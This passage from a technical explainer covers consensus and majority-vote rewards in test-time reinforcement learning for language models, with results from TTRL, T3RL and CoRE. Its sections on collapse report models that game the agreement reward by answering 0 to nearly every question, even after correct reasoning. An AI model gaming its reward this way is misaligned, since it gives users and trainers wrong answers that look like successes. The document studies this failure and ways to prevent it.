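Matching a known target can require less variety as well as more. The model that gave heads a probability of 0.678 needed to become much more predictable, but a reward for variety would have pulled it towards an even split. When the researchers rewarded valid outputs and added a bonus for entropy, the error rose from the untrained model's 0.477 to 0.663 on most of the training families, and from 0.483 to 0.730 on new targets from those families.

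This result is about an entropy bonus, so it isn't direct evidence against methods such as DARLING or GAPO, which reward outputs for differing from others in their group. But those rewards also imply a target. GAPO's reward has nearly the same form as the witness advantage with an even split as the target. An even split is right for choosing a random item from a list, but wrong for simulating a survey in which 90% of people agree.

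## Rewarding agreement with the group

A consensus reward, the opposite of a bonus for rare answers, goes to each output that gives the most common answer in its group. It is useful when nobody knows the correct answer, because the most common answer can stand in for it if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this idea. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model trains on the questions it will later be tested on, without seeing the correct answers. For each question, the trainer samples 64 answers and uses the most common one as the label. An output gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, and GRPO then updates the model on 32 of the 64 outputs. The trainer takes a new vote each time it returns to a question, so the label can change as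 the model changes.

The table shows accuracy before and after training, in percent. The first three tests cover maths, and GPQA is a graduate-level science test with four options per question.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
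| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The maths gains are large, but some of them probably come from the model finishing its answers within the token limit and stating them clearly. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five difficulty levels in MATH-500, below its 36.3% on the middle level. It may have been reaching the 3,072-token limit or failing to state its answer clearly, and it has to avoid both to match the majority. Training raised its score on the easiest level to 71.2% and cut the average answer there from 2,339 tokens to 624. On the hardest level, accuracy rose by only 17 points.

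### Fifteen votes on two answers

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model gives the right one with probability p. For 15 independent samples, the binomial formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right:

Σ C(15, k) p^k (1−p)^(15−k), for k from 8 to 15

With p = 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.79. With p = 0.4, it is wrong with probability 0.79.

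At p = 0.6, a correct output earns the reward if at least seven of its 14 groupmates agree with it, which happens 85% of the time. A wrong output earns it only 31% of the time. Training therefore makes the correct answer more common and the next vote more reliable. At p = 0.4, these percentages are reversed, so training makes the wrong answer more common and more likely to win the next vote.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two causes of a wrong label. The model's most likely answer may be right but lose by chance, or it may itself be wrong. If each sampled answer is right with probability p = 0.6, the right answer loses 21% of majority votes. Collecting more samples helps only in the first case. With 63 samples, the majority is right about 95% of the time at p = 0.6 and wrong about 95% of the time at p = 0.4.

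*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two ways to predict, with little compute, whether voting would help on hard science problems: the level of agreement among a few samples and the model's entropy. Neither was reliable.

### Lucky hits

A wrong label does less damage when a problem has many possible wrong answers, as most maths problems do. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and eight outputs give 7, 7, 7, 12, 9, 15, 20 and 31. The label is 7, the most common answer. The three 7s are wrongly rewarded, and the 12 wrongly gets nothing. But the other four outputs get zero, as they would with the correct label. Zuo and colleagues call it a "lucky hit" when a wrong label still gives an output the correct reward.

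In a test on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, only 37% of the labels were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that its most common answer made up just 16.6% of its outputs.

The 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model began with an accuracy of 12.9%. A rule that gave every output zero would have been right about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. Which outputs training makes more likely matters more than how many rewards are right. In the group of eight, subtracting the mean gives each 7 an advantage of +0.625 and every other output −0.375, including the correct one. Lucky hits limit the damage from a wrong label, since training still discourages four of the mistakes, but they can't teach the model the right answer to that question. The improvement has to come from questions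 where the vote was right, and from whatever the model learns on them that carries over to the others.

GPQA questions have only four options, so wrong answers are more likely to match each other. That may be one reason TTRL gained little on GPQA, though the questions are also outside the maths models' specialty.

### Convergence on the most likely answer

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) proved in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, even when that answer is wrong.

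A simplified version shows why. Suppose the vote is so large that the most likely answer, y*, always wins. The expected reward is then just π(y*), the probability of giving that answer. Let each answer y have an adjustable score, with π(y) proportional to the exponential of its score. Following the gradient changes the scores at these rates:

score of y*: π(y*) × (1 − π(y*))

score of any other answer y: −π(y*) × π(y)

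The first rate is positive and the second is negative, so y*'s lead over every other answer keeps growing, whether or not y* is correct.

With few votes, a different answer can take the lead early by chance, so the result is a tendency that some runs may not follow. Many trainers also penalize moving away from the starting model, but this makes little difference in practice. With a penalty strength of β = 0.1, an answer that starts at 40% would still end above 99.9%.

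A more important simplification is that the argument treats each question separately. If questions were separate, training could do no better than the original model's majority vote, apart from luck. But TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average accuracy on AMC to more than 20 points above the accuracy of its original majority vote. A model uses the same parameters for every question, so what it learns from correctly labelled questions can change its most likely answer to others. Sharing parameters can also lead to a worse failure than an entrenched mistake.

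### The same answer to every question

Rewarding agreement can entrench a mistake. If a model misreads a problem in the same way every time, training makes it certain of the wrong answer. The model can also get the reward without trying to answer the question, because the reward depends only on whether outputs agree. If 60% of its attempts to solve a problem agree, its average reward is 0.6, but it can raise that to 1 by answering 0 to everything.

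Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this happen in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using the most common of 32 answers to each question as the label, and tested it on separate competition problems. With two of their three training sets, its best accuracy roughly matched that of a model trained on the true answers. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, and the reward jumped at about the same time. The collapsed model wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question.

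In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. The model improved at first but collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, when asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly worked out that the solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Both outputs earned the full reward of 1.

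This model could evidently still work through the science, so the collapse had damaged its final answers more than its reasoning. Masking the final answer during the update, as Song and colleagues did with their rarity bonus, might prevent this behavior, because training could no longer make the model more likely to answer 0 after reasoning that leads to 68.4. But the model could still learn to write reasoning that leads to 0.

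The two failures look alike within a group, because every output agrees in both cases, but they differ across questions. A model with entrenched mistakes still gives different answers to different questions and stays accurate on those it usually got right, whereas a model that always answers 0 loses accuracy on those questions too.

Leaving the collapsed state is difficult. When all the outputs agree, every advantage is zero. If one output in a group of eight gives the correct answer while the other seven give the same wrong one, the correct output gets a reward of 0, the others get 1, and GRPO assigns the correct output an advantage of −2.65.

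Yet Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained on just the 30 questions of AIME 2024. They suggest that the model soon settled on one answer to each question, after which the rewards no longer changed it. A large training set keeps providing questions on which the outputs still disagree, so the model can keep gaining reward from a shortcut that works on all of them.

They also tried three ways of preventing the collapse. Stopping early worked well, and a labelled sample of 1% of DAPO was enough to tell when to stop. Training on only the easiest third of the problems delayed the collapse, even when they chose the problems by how strongly the original model's answers agreed. The third method took all the labels from the original model and never updated them. This kept training stable, and accuracy was about the same as the best reached with updated labels. Answering 0 to everything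 no longer earns a high reward with fixed labels, because most of them aren't 0. But fixed labels also preserve the original model's mistakes.

Rahman and colleagues found that the effect of majority voting also depends on the starting model. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths, improved without later collapsing. Llama-3.2-3B failed at first but improved after they had trained it on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and 43,500 worked solutions with correct final answers, which gave it information that majority voting does not provide.

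### Agreement that outruns accuracy

Even without a collapse, agreement can rise much further than accuracy. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 with majority labels, and separately with the true answers. With majority labels, agreement rose much faster and soon approached its limit, while accuracy levelled off at around step 125.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
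|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 59.1 |
| Majority labels | 22.1 | 80.4 |
| True answers | 62.7 | 90.8 |

The last row partly reflects memorization, since the model trained on the answers to its own test. Still, the pattern fits the 15-vote example. Majority labels come much closer to the true answers on MATH-500, where the model is usually right, than on AIME, where it is usually wrong.

Yang and colleagues blame the early levelling-off on what Zuo and colleagues call lucky hits, in which a scattered wrong answer correctly gets zero reward. Yang's measurements show that agreement is a poor guide to accuracy, but not that lucky hits cause the levelling-off. The harm comes from giving the full reward to the most common wrong answer.

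### Checking answers with tools

A vote among a model's own outputs can't reveal an error that most of them share, but running a program can. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) added such a check to TTRL and called the result T3RL. A second language model turns each solution's calculations into a short Python program, and a code interpreter runs it. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one. The rest of the training is the same as in TTRL.

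This lets a correct minority win. If every correct solution passes the check and no wrong one does, 11 correct solutions out of 64 are enough, because they get 55 votes and the wrong ones get 53. Real checks are less reliable, and with one model the verifier judged only 73.2% of solutions correctly. Liao and colleagues therefore give verified solutions extra votes instead of discarding the rest, which worked less well.

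T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and maths test. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Many of the other gains were only one to three points, within the variation between runs, so the consistency of the gains across combinations is better evidence than any single result.

The verifier model scored only 1.7% on AIME, so the gains can't be explained simply by its own knowledge of maths. Using it without running the code raised accuracy from 15.8% to 18.3%, and running the code added the remaining 2.5 points. When each model instead checked its own solutions with code, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct kept nearly all of their gains, but Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 16.7%.

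A tool can supply information only about what it checks. In maths, the program follows the solution's own steps, so it can catch an arithmetic error but may approve a solution that correctly solves the wrong equation. Liao and colleagues also tested logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. A logic solver could check answers to these against the constraints of the puzzle itself. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% after TTRL and 78.5% after T3RL. The puzzles have only four possible answers, so lucky hits were likely to be rare under TTRL.

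T3RL can still reward answers that fail verification. An unverified solution gets one vote, so if all 64 outputs answer 0, then 0 wins and every output earns the full reward, even if none of them passes the check. Skipping questions on which no solution passes would prevent this, but the model would learn nothing from those questions. A poor verifier can also make the labels less stable than those from a plain vote, as happened with a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier.

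### Reweighting the same outputs

Other remedies try to use more of the information in the answers the model has already given. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a plain vote discards a lot of information because it keeps only the winner. A vote of 8 to 7 produces the same label as one of 15 to 0. But *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such methods, notes that refining the vote still leaves the reward tied to the model's own answers.

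*CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) is the most developed example. It treats the 64 outputs as points in a network and links two outputs only if they give the same answer. A link is stronger if the two solutions have similar wording and if the model assigned high probabilities to the words in both. Every output starts with equal weight, and the program repeatedly shifts weight towards outputs with more support from their neighbours until one group dominates. That group's answer becomes the label, and outputs with that answer get larger rewards the better they fit the group.

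A correct minority of n outputs can beat a wrong majority of m only if its links are strong enough. Leaving confidence aside, the condition is

strength of correct links / strength of wrong links > (m − 1) / (n − 1)

For eight correct outputs to beat 24 wrong ones, the links between the correct outputs must be more than 23/7, or about 3.3, times as strong as those between the wrong ones. Similar wording alone can't produce that ratio, because CoRE's settings keep the wording part of each link between 0.55 and 1. This limits the ratio to about 1.8, which would let eight correct outputs beat at most 13 wrong ones.

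Higher confidence can compensate for being in the minority. In the experiments, correct solutions were confident enough to multiply the required ratio by about 0.29, lowering it from 3.3 to 0.95. The eight correct outputs can then win even if their wording is no more alike than that of the 24 wrong ones. If the wrong solutions were more confident by the same margin, the required ratio would instead rise to about 11. Confidence is therefore unlikely to help a correct minority overcome an entrenched mistake, because models make such mistakes confidently.

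Mehrish and Vascon compared CoRE with plain voting in 42 combinations of model and test. On average, CoRE raised accuracy over the untrained models by 21.7 points, and voting by 20.4. Using only confidence or only the network did about as well as plain voting, as their analysis had predicted. CoRE helped most on harder maths problems where the outputs disagreed. For Qwen2.5-7B on the hardest level of MATH-500, it reached 56.9%, and voting reached 50.7%. It did worse than voting in some other cases, such as Qwen3-8B on AIME, where it scored 42.8% to voting's 46.7%.

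CoRE does not help once every output answers 0, because there is no other group to prefer. Its graded rewards may even add a new incentive to make the solutions more alike. Outputs that agree can still differ in wording and so receive slightly different rewards, which GRPO turns into full-sized advantages when it divides by the standard deviation. Training could then keep changing the model after all the outputs give the same wrong answer, when a plain vote would have stopped changing it.
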